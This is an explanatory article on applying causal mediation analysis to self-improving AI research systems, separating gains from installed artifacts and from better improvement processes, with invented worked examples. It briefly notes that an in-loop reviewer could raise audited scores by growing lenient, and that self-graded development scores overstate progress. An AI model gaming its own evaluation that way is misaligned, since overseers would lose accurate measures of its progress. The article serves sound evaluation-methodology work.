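# Causal mediation analysis of self-improving AI research systems: installed changes versus a better improvement process

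## Two ways a self-modifying research system can get better

An automated AI research system is a program, usually built around a large language model, that looks for ways to improve an AI system. It proposes a change, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the result looks good. Some of these programs can also edit their own code, which gives them two ways to raise their scores. They can install better parts, such as a better training script, or they can get better at finding improvements, so that later experiments produce larger gains. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes that produce it, is an obvious candidate for telling the two apart.

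*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines from I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design more capable successors to the 1987 work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, on programs that generate and test modified versions of themselves. For decades such programs had to search through raw network weights or something close to assembly code. Language models let them search through readable text and ordinary source code instead, and working laboratories now use the idea. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents at AI companies now write code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

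### The loop and its parts

A coding agent can be given the single job of tuning the script that trains a small language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks this kind of loop into seven steps. The agent proposes a modification, such as a different learning rate, and edits the script. The script runs for a fixed number of minutes, which limits how much compute one bad idea can use. The agent then reads the score. If the score improved, the agent commits the change, and if not, it rolls the script back. It logs the hypothesis and the result, then starts again with a longer log to learn from.

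The agent could also edit its own search procedure. Qu and Lu (2026) built roughly this system in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, using a benchmark published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Their inner loop made 30 proposals, each with 300 seconds of training. After the 10th and 20th proposals, an outer loop running on the same language model read the search code and added a new mechanism to it. One was a "tabu list", which blocks the agent from proposing settings it has just tried.

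The *artifact* is whatever does the task. In the example it is the training script, and in other systems it can be solver code, a prompt, a stored skill or a trained model. An *object change* is a change to the artifact. The *improver* is the machinery that proposes, tests and accepts changes, a definition close to the one in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the example it consists of the search code, the prompts that steer it and the rule for keeping a change. Some components, including the language model, can be part of both the artifact and the improver. A *round* is one cycle in which the improver proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or rejects it.

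A rejected change can still inform later ones. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an outer agent edits a program that writes strategies for games in which players can cooperate or exploit one another. When a change fails, the system restores the old files, but the agent's next prompt still contains the failed edit and its score. The program can therefore stay the same for a dozen rounds while the information guiding the search keeps growing.

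There are also two kinds of score. The *development score* is the one the loop uses to choose which changes to keep. The *audited score* comes from tasks and a grader that played no part in that choice. When the loop selects from many noisy trials, the ones it keeps are partly good and partly lucky, so the development score overstates progress. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives its agents external measurements of each trial. This is a sensible defence against an agent that grades its own work, but it does little to reduce the overstatement, because a score that feeds back into the search is still a development score. Qu and Lu's headline numbers are also development scores, because they report the same quantity that decided which changes survived.

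The last term is the *continuation budget*, the fixed number of further rounds or fixed amount of compute that a system gets before an evaluator takes its audited score. A better search procedure doesn't change the score when it is installed. It raises the score only through what it later finds, and any search finds more with more compute, so comparisons of improvers make sense only under a fixed budget. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, similarly values a learning procedure by the learner it produces from a common starting point under a fixed budget.

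### One-off gains and continuing gains

To see why the source of a gain matters, suppose a system has an audited score of 50 and its improver adds 2 points per round. One modification installs a better artifact, which immediately adds 10 points but doesn't change the improver. Another keeps the same artifact but makes the improver add 3 points per round instead of 2.

| Further rounds | No modification | Better artifact | Better improver |
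|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

The better artifact starts and ends 10 points ahead of the unmodified system. The better improver gains one point on the unmodified system every round, so it is 10 points ahead after ten rounds and 20 after twenty. Its lead keeps growing for as long as the rates hold.

In the row for ten rounds, both systems score 80, so an audit at that point would miss that the two modifications lead to very different scores later. An evaluator who audits immediately after the modifications concludes that the better improver was worthless.

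Rates of improvement do not usually stay constant, though. Suppose the score cannot pass 100, and the old improver closes 4% of the remaining distance each round while the new one closes 6%. Starting from a score of 50, they gain the same 2 and 3 points as before in the first round. After *n* rounds the better improver leads the unmodified system by 50 × (0.96ⁿ − 0.94ⁿ) points. That lead is 6.3 points at round ten, peaks at about 7.6 around round twenty, and has shrunk to 4.2 by round fifty. The better artifact's lead is 10 × 0.96ⁿ, which falls from the first round on, to 6.6 points at round ten, 4.4 at round twenty, and 1.3 at round fifty. Both leads eventually shrink because of the ceiling. The improver's lasts longer, but how much longer depends on how returns diminish, which nobody knows in advance.

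Qu and Lu's experiment shows rather extreme diminishing returns. Their score measures how many bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. With the original search code, all three repeats went nearly the same way. The agent found one useful change in the second round and another in the third, then kept proposing those two, with up to 22 rejections in a row. The average gain was 0.009. When the outer loop rewrote the search code, the average gain was 0.045, five times as large, although one of the three repeats did barely better than the original code.

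Most of that larger gain came from one discovery, a smaller batch size (the amount of data the script processes before each update of the model). Batch size is just a number in the training script, so anyone could copy it into the original script, restore the original search code, and keep the benefit. The comparison has only three repeats per side, but it is decent evidence that the rewritten search did better over those 30 rounds. It is much weaker evidence that the rewritten search would beat the old code over the next 30 rounds, starting from a script that already has the smaller batch size. Qu and Lu list tests across other tasks and random seeds as future work.

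Recent definitions of *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system improves the process by which it improves, tend to include this forward-looking comparison. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a round as recursive gain if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer, or a greater one with the same resources. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires, for its highest level, greater later gains from shared starting points, with matched budgets and independent tests. A rising score meets neither standard, since a fixed improver can produce one for quite a while. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that it supported better production of updates "in limited settings" but did not establish reliable acceleration. For robots, Luo and colleagues found no physical study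 that had isolated a gain from recursion.

The difference matters to governments because a laboratory with a better improver may make its next jump sooner than one that has installed a better part and needs another find first. AISI warns that faster AI research could outrun the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards, but adds that progress could also slow down. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workshop at which experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated, and looks for evidence that would help clarify the question. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from the recursive kind. Comparing benchmark scores before and after an upgrade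 is not enough to distinguish them.

### Why a before-and-after score is not an attribution

In statistical terms, the *treatment* in this example is the installation of the modification, and the *outcome* is the audited score at the end of the continuation budget. Each system has two *potential outcomes*, the score it would reach with the modification and the score it would reach without it. The effect of the modification is the difference between these scores, but any one run reveals only one of them.

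The score from before the modification can stand in for the missing outcome only if the score would have stayed the same without the modification. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, calls this assumption strong and untestable, and illustrates the problem with a headache. Suppose someone had a headache yesterday and took no aspirin, then took aspirin today and has no headache. The person yesterday and the person today are two different experimental units, each with two potential outcomes, and we observe only one for each. The headache might have gone away today without the pill.

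The assumption does not hold for a research loop, which is designed to change the score with or without the modification. In the table, the system with the better improver goes from 50 to 80 in ten rounds, but the unmodified system would have reached 70 by then. The modification is therefore responsible for 10 of the 30 points gained, and the old improver would have supplied the other 20.

In one arm of Qu and Lu's experiment, the outer loop held its sessions and wrote its mechanisms. Two of the three repeats improved by 0.063 and 0.039, far more than the original search code had managed. But the run reports showed that the new code had never been successfully applied, so a reader who saw only the arm's label and scores would have credited a mechanism that was not running.

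Chance adds to the difficulty. Before any tuning, the training script in these experiments scored from 1.094 to 1.114, depending on the random data order and starting weights. That spread of 0.020 is more than twice the average gain from the original search code.

Comparing modified systems with unmodified ones is better than comparing before with after, but *confounders*, which are common causes of the treatment and the outcome, can bias the comparison. Ding simulates 500 patients and a drug that lowers their health score by about 0.5 on average. A "perfect doctor" treats exactly the patients the drug will not harm. The treated patients then score about 2.2 points higher than the untreated ones, because the drug works best on people who would have been relatively healthy even without it, and the doctor's choices fill the treated group with them. When a second doctor assigns the drug by coin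 flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

An improver that decides for itself when to rewrite its search code can confound a comparison between runs with and without rewrites. It may rewrite the code mostly in runs that are already going well, because those runs have spare rounds. The rewritten runs will then look good whatever the rewriting did. Engineers can also confound the comparison, for example by repairing the search code and cleaning the training data in the same week.

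A *mediator* is something that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Here it is the improver. The modification can raise the audited score by installing a better script, and also by altering the search code, which then finds better scripts in later rounds. The search code can raise the score only by changing the script, so an inventory of the final script won't separate the two routes. The useful distinction is between script changes that arrived with the modification and those that the altered improver found later.

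### The question in exact form

How much of the measured gain would remain if an evaluator installed the new components but kept the old improver?

Y(o, p) is the audited score when improver p starts from artifact o and runs for the continuation budget. In an example, again with invented numbers, a single modification adds 4 points to the artifact at once and raises the improver's yield from 2 points a round to 2.6. With steady returns and a budget of ten rounds, the old artifact with the old improver reaches 50 + 20 = 70. The new artifact with the new improver reaches 50 + 4 + 26 = 80, for a total gain of 10. The new artifact with the old improver reaches 50 + 4 + 20 = 74. So 4 of the 10 points would remain without the change to the improver, and the other 6 depend on it.

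That answer applies only to that budget. With twenty rounds, the total gain is 16 points, of which the same 4 remain. With no further rounds, the total gain is 4 points and all of it remains. The claim that "40% of the gain came from new components" is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget.

The score of 80 comes from an ordinary run of the modified system, and the 70 from a control run without the modification. The 74 comes from a system that pairs the new script with the old search code, a combination that occurs in neither run.

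## Which changes count as artifacts and which as machinery

An engineer who wants to pair a new script with old search code first has to decide which parts of the system belong to the script and which to the search. This is easy in Qu and Lu's loop, because the two are in separate files. Many research systems are harder to divide, and researchers writing in 2026 divide them in different ways.

### Definitions from 2026

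Qu and Lu distinguish artifact-level self-improvement, which improves a prompt, a skill or a piece of code, from mechanism-level self-improvement, which improves whatever generates, evaluates, revises and deploys such things. The distinction doesn't depend on file format. Python code implements the mechanism in their system, but they point out that a prompt, a skill or an evaluator could do so in another. For example, a prompt that tells an agent how to answer customers is an artifact, while a prompt that tells it which experiments to try next is part of the mechanism.

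Luo and colleagues use three levels instead of two. A learner L acquires the ability to do the task. A learning procedure P turns experience into updates. Its four parts choose what experience to collect, evaluate the outcomes, select the training data and apply the update. An improver I revises the procedure. They write P(L) for the learner that P produces from L on a fixed budget, and J(L) for L's score on a protected test. From a common starting learner L₀, a new procedure P′ is better than P if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). The improver maps a record of failures F to a procedure I(F), so its quality shows only two steps later, in the learners that its procedures produce.

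The broader definition of an improver, as all the machinery that proposes, tests and accepts changes, covers both P and I. Separating them is still useful because it shows how much the classification depends on the choice of learner. If the learner in Qu and Lu's system is the training script, the search code is the procedure and the outer loop that rewrites the search code is the improver. But the script trains a small language model, which could equally be called the learner. Luo and colleagues class an editor of "update-generating training code" as an improver. On that reading, the script is part of the procedure, and even the original search code, which never changes in the control runs, is an improver.

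*From Grind to Grasp* compares whole systems rather than sorting their components. A successor r′ shows recursive gain over its producer r if w(r′) < w(r), where w is the least work a system needs to make an improvement of a given size. The producer must also have contributed, meaning that varying some part of it would have changed how the successor was made. The size of each improvement is relative to the system that made it, since a fixed target can become easier to reach just because the system has moved closer to it.

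This is a good test of whether a successor is better at improving. It can't divide a gain in score between artifacts and machinery, though, because it doesn't identify the components responsible. To divide the gain, an analyst still needs a rule for sorting components into those two categories.

### A working criterion

A simple rule assigns a component to the improver if altering it changes how the system produces later modifications. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a proposal for a multi-agent architecture, uses nearly the same idea to define recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement is recursive when accepted changes alter the improvement operator or the space it searches, and so alter the distribution of future candidates. Repeating a fixed prompt that asks the agent to reflect on its work does not meet this definition.

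Taken literally, the rule is too generous. The agent in Qu and Lu's loop reads the current best script before each proposal, so any change to the script changes the next proposal, and the entire system would count as improver. Liu and colleagues write a round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the improver I takes the current target X and some feedback Φ, and returns a new target. The target is an input, so of course changing it changes the output. The remedy is to hold the input still. Liu and colleagues do not set out tests for sorting components, but their formula suggests two:

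- **Artifact check.** Stop all further rounds, alter the component, and measure the score. If the score moves, the component is part of the artifact.
- **Improver check.** Give the machinery the same artifact to edit and the same budget, and alter the component only inside the machinery. If the changes that it proposes or accepts are different, the component is part of the improver.

A component that passes both checks has a dual role.

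A change can pass the improver check and still do harm. Qu and Lu also tested an intermediate loop that reviewed the log after every five proposals, froze settings that had repeatedly failed, and wrote guidance for the agent. They regard this as tuning an existing mechanism, which they consider categorically different from writing new search code. But the frozen list and the guidance both pass the improver check, and they did some harm. After a larger batch size failed, the loop froze that setting, so the agent never tried a smaller batch size, which was the best change available.

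### Hard cases

A skill library is a store of reusable procedures, and whether it counts as an artifact or as machinery depends on which agent calls them. *RSIFlow* (2026) describes a system in which a task agent has skills for doing the task and a meta agent has separate skills for diagnosing faults and choosing what to fix. If the two agents shared a library, an analyst would have to classify each skill individually, and some, such as a skill for reading error logs, might well serve both agents.

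A memory of past failures passes the improver check if its contents affect what the machinery proposes. One experiment suggests that these contents can matter more than the agent that reads them. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a meta agent uses a pool of recorded failures to produce repairs for another agent. The researchers rebuilt the meta agent from scratch on different software, but kept the failures, the procedure for locating faults and the rule for accepting changes. On 86 tasks, the rebuilt version scored 1.45 points lower than the original, which is well within the noise because two runs of an identical package could differ by about 7 points in either direction. The two meta agents shared no code but produced essentially the same repair from the same sixteen failures.

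The researchers read this as evidence that the failures account for the improvement. The result is suggestive, but the confidence interval runs from −7.85 to +4.65 points, so it does not rule out a real difference of several points. The fault-finding procedure and the acceptance rule also stayed the same and may account for part of the improvement. The improver check would require the reverse comparison, in which the failures change and the rest stays the same.

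Papers also disagree about whether a growing memory changes the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* treats the accumulation of optimizer statistics under an unchanged procedure as running the procedure, not revising it. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, count an improver as better if knowledge from earlier repairs leads it to better procedures on new failures than it would have produced without that knowledge. When dividing a gain, specifying the memory's contents matters more than choosing a label for them. The same search code behaves differently with an empty log than with a full one, so Y(o, p) has no definite value until p includes those contents.

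An evaluator inside the loop is part of the improver, because it affects which candidates survive even if the proposals stay the same. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) separates the mechanism that makes a change from the criterion for keeping it, but allows that one component can do both jobs. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer agent together with a coding agent. The reviewer supplies an extra signal on each coding task before the full benchmark evaluation. If that reviewer also graded the audit, it could raise the score merely by becoming more lenient. The audit therefore needs the same grader for every version, and that grader must come from outside the loop.

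A faster training kernel (the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on a chip) is harder to classify. Suppose each experiment trains a model for a fixed number of steps and takes one hour, and the new kernel cuts this to half an hour. With a continuation budget of 20 hours, the system can now run 40 experiments instead of 20. If each experiment adds half a point on average, the kernel adds 10 points, all from extra search. With a continuation budget of 20 rounds, it adds nothing. *From Grind to Grasp* also depends on the choice of units, because it requires a rule for what counts as work. The kernel reduces the work needed for the next improvement if work is measured in hours of chip time, but not if it is measured in number of experiments.

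The kernel can also be part of the artifact. In Qu and Lu's loop, each experiment trains for a fixed 300 seconds, so a faster kernel would fit more training steps into that time and probably improve the score immediately. The smaller batch size helped for the same reason.

When one model both solves tasks and proposes changes, further training may improve both its solutions and its proposals. *RSIFlow* separates the two by keeping the weights of the meta agent's base model fixed, so its improver can change only through the code, skills and plans around the model. Luo and colleagues note that when an improver learns through its weights, withholding what it has learned requires a separate experimental design. Knowledge in a memory file is easy to remove, but reloading the old weights undoes everything that training changed, including any gains in general ability.

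### One program in two roles

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear example of dual-role code. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. A review of the parent's test logs produces an idea for a new feature, which the parent writes into its own code. The resulting child then takes a coding benchmark, and it joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

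The system's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. Its new features included better tools for editing code. These tools pass both checks because the agent uses them to solve benchmark tasks and to write its successor.

Zhang and colleagues see this overlap as an advantage. They argue that modifying an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent with a higher coding score should also be better at modifying itself. But the overlap makes it harder to divide a gain, because a single score reflects both abilities. The two abilities can also diverge. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses a mismatch between benchmark performance and the potential for self-improvement by rating an agent on how well its descendants perform.

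In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the agents used o3-mini to solve the tasks but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves. The Polyglot score therefore came from the agent's code combined with a model that did none of the editing. This weakens the argument that one score measures both task-solving and self-editing ability, but it also shows that engineers can change the model in one role without changing it in the other, even when both roles share code.

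*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits one program into a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent's first prompt is only an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. During the runs, it added a performance tracker and a memory of which versions had done well and why. It consulted this memory when planning later edits, so these were changes to the improver. It also gave the task agent checklists for reviewing papers, which were object changes. The meta agent could not edit the evaluator, the tasks or the language model, or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

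The system's pseudocode separates the agent that edits from the agent being edited. An ordinary step is a.Modify(a, A), where the agent before the dot does the editing, the agent inside the brackets is edited, and A is the archive. The control runs implement the improver check by using a⁰.Modify(a, A), so the initial agent does all the editing, however much the edited agent has changed. The separation also allowed the researchers to transfer a meta agent to a new task without its task agent, and the transfer kept nearly all of the benefit.

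The separation is imperfect because any helper code or language model that both parts use still has a dual role. Names can also be misleading. In one experiment, the task agent grades solutions to mathematics problems, so a better grader there is an artifact, not part of the improver.

### Two causal graphs

Even after sorting every component, an analyst who ignores time can get a meaningless answer. A causal graph helps show why. It has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second with all other variables held fixed.

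Suppose an engineer installs a better training script (the artifact) and better search code (the improver) in the same update. The graph has arrows from the update to both the artifact and the improver, and from each of them to the audited score, but no arrow between the two. In this side-by-side graph, it makes sense to ask what share of the update's effect on the score went through each part, because the engineer could have installed either one without the other.

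Suppose the update changes only the search code. In the next round, the new search code produces a different script, edits it to produce another, and continues until the budget runs out. The graph is a chain from the update to the search code, through each script in turn, to the score. It has no direct arrow from the search code to the score, because the grader runs the final script without using the search code.

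*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives equations for such a chain, with x for the learner, φ for the improver and D for the experience available in a round:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ), where improver φₜ carries out the update U

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

The improver shapes the next learner, and the learner helps shape the next improver. With the dates, every arrow in the graph points forward in time. Without them, the graph would need arrows in both directions between artifact and improver, forming a loop, which standard mediation analysis does not allow.

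In the chain, essentially all of the improver's effect on the score passes through artifacts. The exceptions are audits that let the system keep searching during the test and dual-role components that do some of the tested work themselves. If no date is specified, the share of the gain that came through artifacts is therefore about 100%. This holds for both good and poor improvers, so the share doesn't help distinguish them.

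Suppose a modification adds 4 points at once and raises the improver's yield from 2 points a round to 2.6. Over ten rounds, the modification adds 10 points in total. An analyst could divide the run at some round, keep the script from that round, and let the old improver finish the remaining rounds. How much of the 10-point gain remains depends heavily on which round the analyst chooses.

| Round at which the old improver takes over | Gain that remains | Gain that is lost |
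|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

After five rounds, the modified system has reached 67 and the unmodified one 60. The old improver would add 10 points to each by round ten, so 7 points of the gain would remain. The "artifact share" of the same gain is 40%, 70% or 100%, depending only on the date, because each later date moves more of the new improver's output into the script.

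Qu and Lu's experiment has the same ambiguity. If the modification is the new search code, the script is the same with and without it at the moment the outer loop installs it, so none of the gain can come from an installed artifact and the whole effect belongs to the improver. If the modification is instead the replacement of the original system by the complete final one, it includes the script with its smaller batch size, and most of the gain becomes an artifact gain. Both descriptions are correct, but one concerns the effect of installing the search code and the other the effect of replacing the whole system.

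The side-by-side graph comes from cutting a chain of rounds at one date. The artifact and the improver are the versions that exist on that date, and all later rounds fall under the continuation budget. Y(o, p) summarises those later rounds as a single score.

### What an analyst must declare first

The analyst first has to identify the modification, which should be the code that actually ran. Qu and Lu discarded a preliminary run after discovering a bug that made every new mechanism silently fall back to the original search code. In one run they reported, the outer loop's first module needed a library that the machine didn't have, so the system restored the old code. The next session produced a working module.

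That run also shows why the date must be explicit. Its new search code could affect only the last ten of the 30 proposals, whereas in another run new code was active from the tenth proposal onwards. An average over these runs mixes modifications that had different amounts of time to improve results.

The analyst next declares whether each component belongs to the artifact, the improver or both. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends a sensible default for comparing two improvers. Both start with a learner that has the same policy, memory and normalization statistics, and each improver keeps its own update code, parameters and memory of earlier improvements. The analyst must also define where the system ends. Koch points out that a model, a model with its optimizer, and a whole automated pipeline are different systems, so a claim of self-modification has to specify which one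 it concerns. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, the rule for selecting parents affects every later modification, but the system cannot change it. An analyst can treat this rule as a fixed part of the improver or as part of the surroundings, provided it stays the same on both sides of the comparison.

Finally, the continuation budget needs a unit, such as rounds or chip-hours, and a rule about whether the improver may keep changing itself while the budget lasts. *Hyperagents* specifies both in its improvement@k measure. A fixed meta agent produces up to *k* new task agents from a starting one, the best is chosen on validation tasks, and the measure is its gain in test score over the starting agent. Qu and Lu fixed the number of proposals but not the total time, so the outer loop's sessions took extra time. Two sessions of about three minutes each add about six minutes to the 150 minutes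 of training in a run, which is a small advantage here but might not be with a slower outer loop.

A complete declaration for the run in which the outer loop wrote the tabu list might read as follows. The modification is the tabu-list module, dated just after the tenth proposal, once the experimenter has confirmed from the logs that it loaded. The artifact is the training script as it stood then. The improver consists of the search code, the frozen settings, the guidance, the log of past proposals and the rule for keeping a change. The language model stays the same throughout. The continuation budget is the remaining 20 proposals at 300 seconds each, with the outer loop switched off so that it can't rewrite the search code again.

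## Direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Once an analyst has specified the modification, its date and the continuation budget, they have four systems to score, because either version of the script can run with either version of the search code. Runs of the same pair can end at different scores, so Y(o, p) has to be an average over repeated runs.

Suppose a modification replaces both the script and the search code, and the audited score is the fraction of test problems that the system solves. Before any further rounds, the old script scores 0.30 and the new one 0.36. After ten rounds, the four pairs reach these scores, all of them invented:

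| | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|
| Old artifact | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| New artifact | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Ordinary runs produce only the scores 0.40 and 0.60. The other two come from *hybrid systems*, which combine one version's artifact with the other version's improver.

### Total, controlled and natural effects

The epidemiology paper *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that randomizing only the exposure is not enough to separate its direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. For a research system, randomizing only the exposure would mean comparing only modified with unmodified systems, which yields the scores of 0.40 and 0.60 but neither hybrid score.

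*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) defines both effects without assuming a linear model. Its examples concern patients and job applicants, but the definitions also apply when the exposure is the modification and the intermediate variable is the improver. Here, p₀ is the improver the system would have without the modification, and p₁ is the improver it has with the modification.

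The *total effect* is the whole gain:

TE = Y(new, p₁) − Y(old, p₀) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

The *controlled direct effect* is the gain from the new artifact when the evaluator gives both systems the same improver p:

CDE(p) = Y(new, p) − Y(old, p)

This is 0.10 if the evaluator chooses the old improver and 0.16 if the evaluator chooses the new one.

The *natural direct effect* is the gain from the new artifact with the improver left as it would have been without the modification:

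NDE = Y(new, p₀) − Y(old, p₀) = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

The *natural indirect effect* is the further gain when the improver also changes to what the modification makes it:

NIE = Y(new, p₁) − Y(new, p₀) = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

The natural effects add up to the total effect because the hybrid score of 0.50 cancels out. Andrews and Didelez (2020) define the natural effects this way in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*.

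In the example, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect for the old improver, because every unmodified run has the same old improver. The two can differ when improvers vary from run to run. Suppose that, without the modification, half of the runs would have had a tabu list in their search code. If the new script adds 0.14 with a tabu list and 0.06 without one, the natural direct effect is the average, 0.10. The controlled direct effect is 0.14 if the evaluator gives every run a tabu list and 0.06 if the evaluator removes it from all of them. An engineer installing the script in existing systems needs the natural direct effect, or a controlled direct effect if they plan to standardize the search code.

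Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated. The controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor sets the aspirin at an effective dose. Similarly, if a training script has twenty new settings that the old search code cannot vary, the script's natural direct effect may be zero even though the whole gain depends on the script.

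A controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. The evaluator can block the route through the improver by holding the improver fixed, but the direct route contains no variable to hold fixed. Pearl's solution is to switch off a route instead of fixing a variable. In one of his examples, a firm wants to know what a decision would earn if the firm could conceal it from a competitor, who would then behave as it would have without the decision. Similarly, a laboratory might ask what an update would gain if it affected the script but not the search code.

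### Why the order of replacement matters

The natural effects above change the artifact first and the improver second. An analyst could just as well reverse the order and go from 0.40 to 0.60 through the other hybrid. Installing the new improver first adds 0.04, and installing the new artifact afterwards adds 0.16.

| Order | Credit to artifact | Credit to improver |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact first | 0.10 | 0.10 |
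| Improver first | 0.16 | 0.04 |

So the new artifact is responsible for 50% of the gain or 80% of it, and nothing about the systems has changed between the two calculations. The difference is the *interaction*, the amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains:

Y(new, new) − Y(new, old) − Y(old, new) + Y(old, old) = 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.44 + 0.40 = 0.06

An interaction like this could arise if the new search code can vary several settings at once and the new script has more settings worth varying. In either order, the interaction is counted as part of the effect of the component added second.

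Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, write the total effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect, in both orders. Papers differ in which quantity they call the natural indirect effect. Pearl's version keeps the old artifact and changes only the improver, which gives 0.04 in the example. Adding the natural direct effect of 0.10 gives 0.14, which omits the interaction of 0.06. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect of making a change minus the indirect effect of undoing it. With the new artifact in place, undoing the improver change has an effect of −0.10, so the total is 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. Readers of a published "indirect effect" for a research system therefore need to know which artifact the improvers worked on.

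The artifact's share of the effect also depends on the direction of the comparison. If engineers roll the whole modification back, the same formulas apply with 0.60 as the starting point. Restoring the old artifact first lowers the outcome by 0.16, and then restoring the old improver lowers it by another 0.04. The artifact therefore accounts for four-fifths of the loss from removal, compared with half of the gain from installation.

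Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, give a more extreme case, in which smoking raises blood pressure and the risk of heart disease depends on the product of the two. The formulas attribute the whole effect to blood pressure when smoking goes from 0 to 1, but none of it when smoking goes from 1 to 0. Kawakami and Tian call this a paradox, though they accept that the natural effects remain valid causal quantities. It seems less paradoxical if the question specifies the starting point, because adding a part to an old system is a different operation from removing it from a new one.

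An interaction can also be negative. In Qu and Lu's experiment, the rewritten search code found the smaller batch size by itself. Suppose a modification installs both a script that already has the smaller batch size and search code that would have found it anyway. The scores might be 0.40 for the old system, 0.50 with either new component alone, and 0.52 with both, so the interaction is −0.08. The analyst then attributes 0.10 of the 0.12 gain to whichever component they install first and 0.02 to the other. Negative interactions like this are probably common, because a good improver would eventually have found many of the artifacts that engineers install.

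When there is no interaction, the order makes no difference. In the earlier example where the old system reached 70 and the modified one 80, the hybrids would have reached 74 and 76, so the artifact accounted for 4 points in either order. That example assumed each improver adds the same amount per round whatever script it works on, which is a strong assumption about any real search.

The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure effects. Pearl notes that an analyst can measure effects as ratios, although differences are far more common. If the fully modified system had scored 0.55 instead of 0.60, there would have been an interaction of 0.01 on the difference scale but none on the ratio scale, because the new artifact would have multiplied the score by 1.25 with either improver.

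### Reporting both orders, the interaction or an average

The simplest remedy is to report both orders. The four differences they contain each answer a question about a decision that somebody might take.

| Decision | Change in audited score |
|---|---|
| Install only the new artifact | +0.10 |
| Install only the new improver | +0.04 |
| Remove the new improver from the modified system | −0.10 |
| Remove the new artifact from the modified system | −0.16 |

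Robins and Greenland similarly conclude that if an exposure and an intermediate variable interact in causing a disease, even a trial that randomizes both the exposure and a treatment that blocks the intermediate cannot separate direct from indirect effects. Such a trial can still estimate how much of the disease caused by the exposure doctors could prevent by controlling the intermediate. In the example, the corresponding quantity is the share of the gain that would disappear if engineers restored the old improver, which is 0.10 out of 0.20. A regulator considering a limit on changes to improvers would want this number, and doesn't need to decide how to divide the interaction between direct and indirect effects.

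The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed a four-part decomposition that reports the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. The analyst chooses a reference level for the mediator and measures the direct effect at that level. For a research system, a useful reference level is no search, which corresponds to the starting scores of 0.30 and 0.36.

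| Part | Calculation | Meaning in the example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0.36 − 0.30 | Gain from the new script with no search | 0.06 |
| Reference interaction | (0.50 − 0.40) − (0.36 − 0.30) | The old improver gets more out of the new script | 0.04 |
| Mediated interaction | 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.44 + 0.40 | The new improver has an extra advantage on the new script | 0.06 |
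| Pure indirect effect | 0.44 − 0.40 | The new improver gets more out of the old script | 0.04 |

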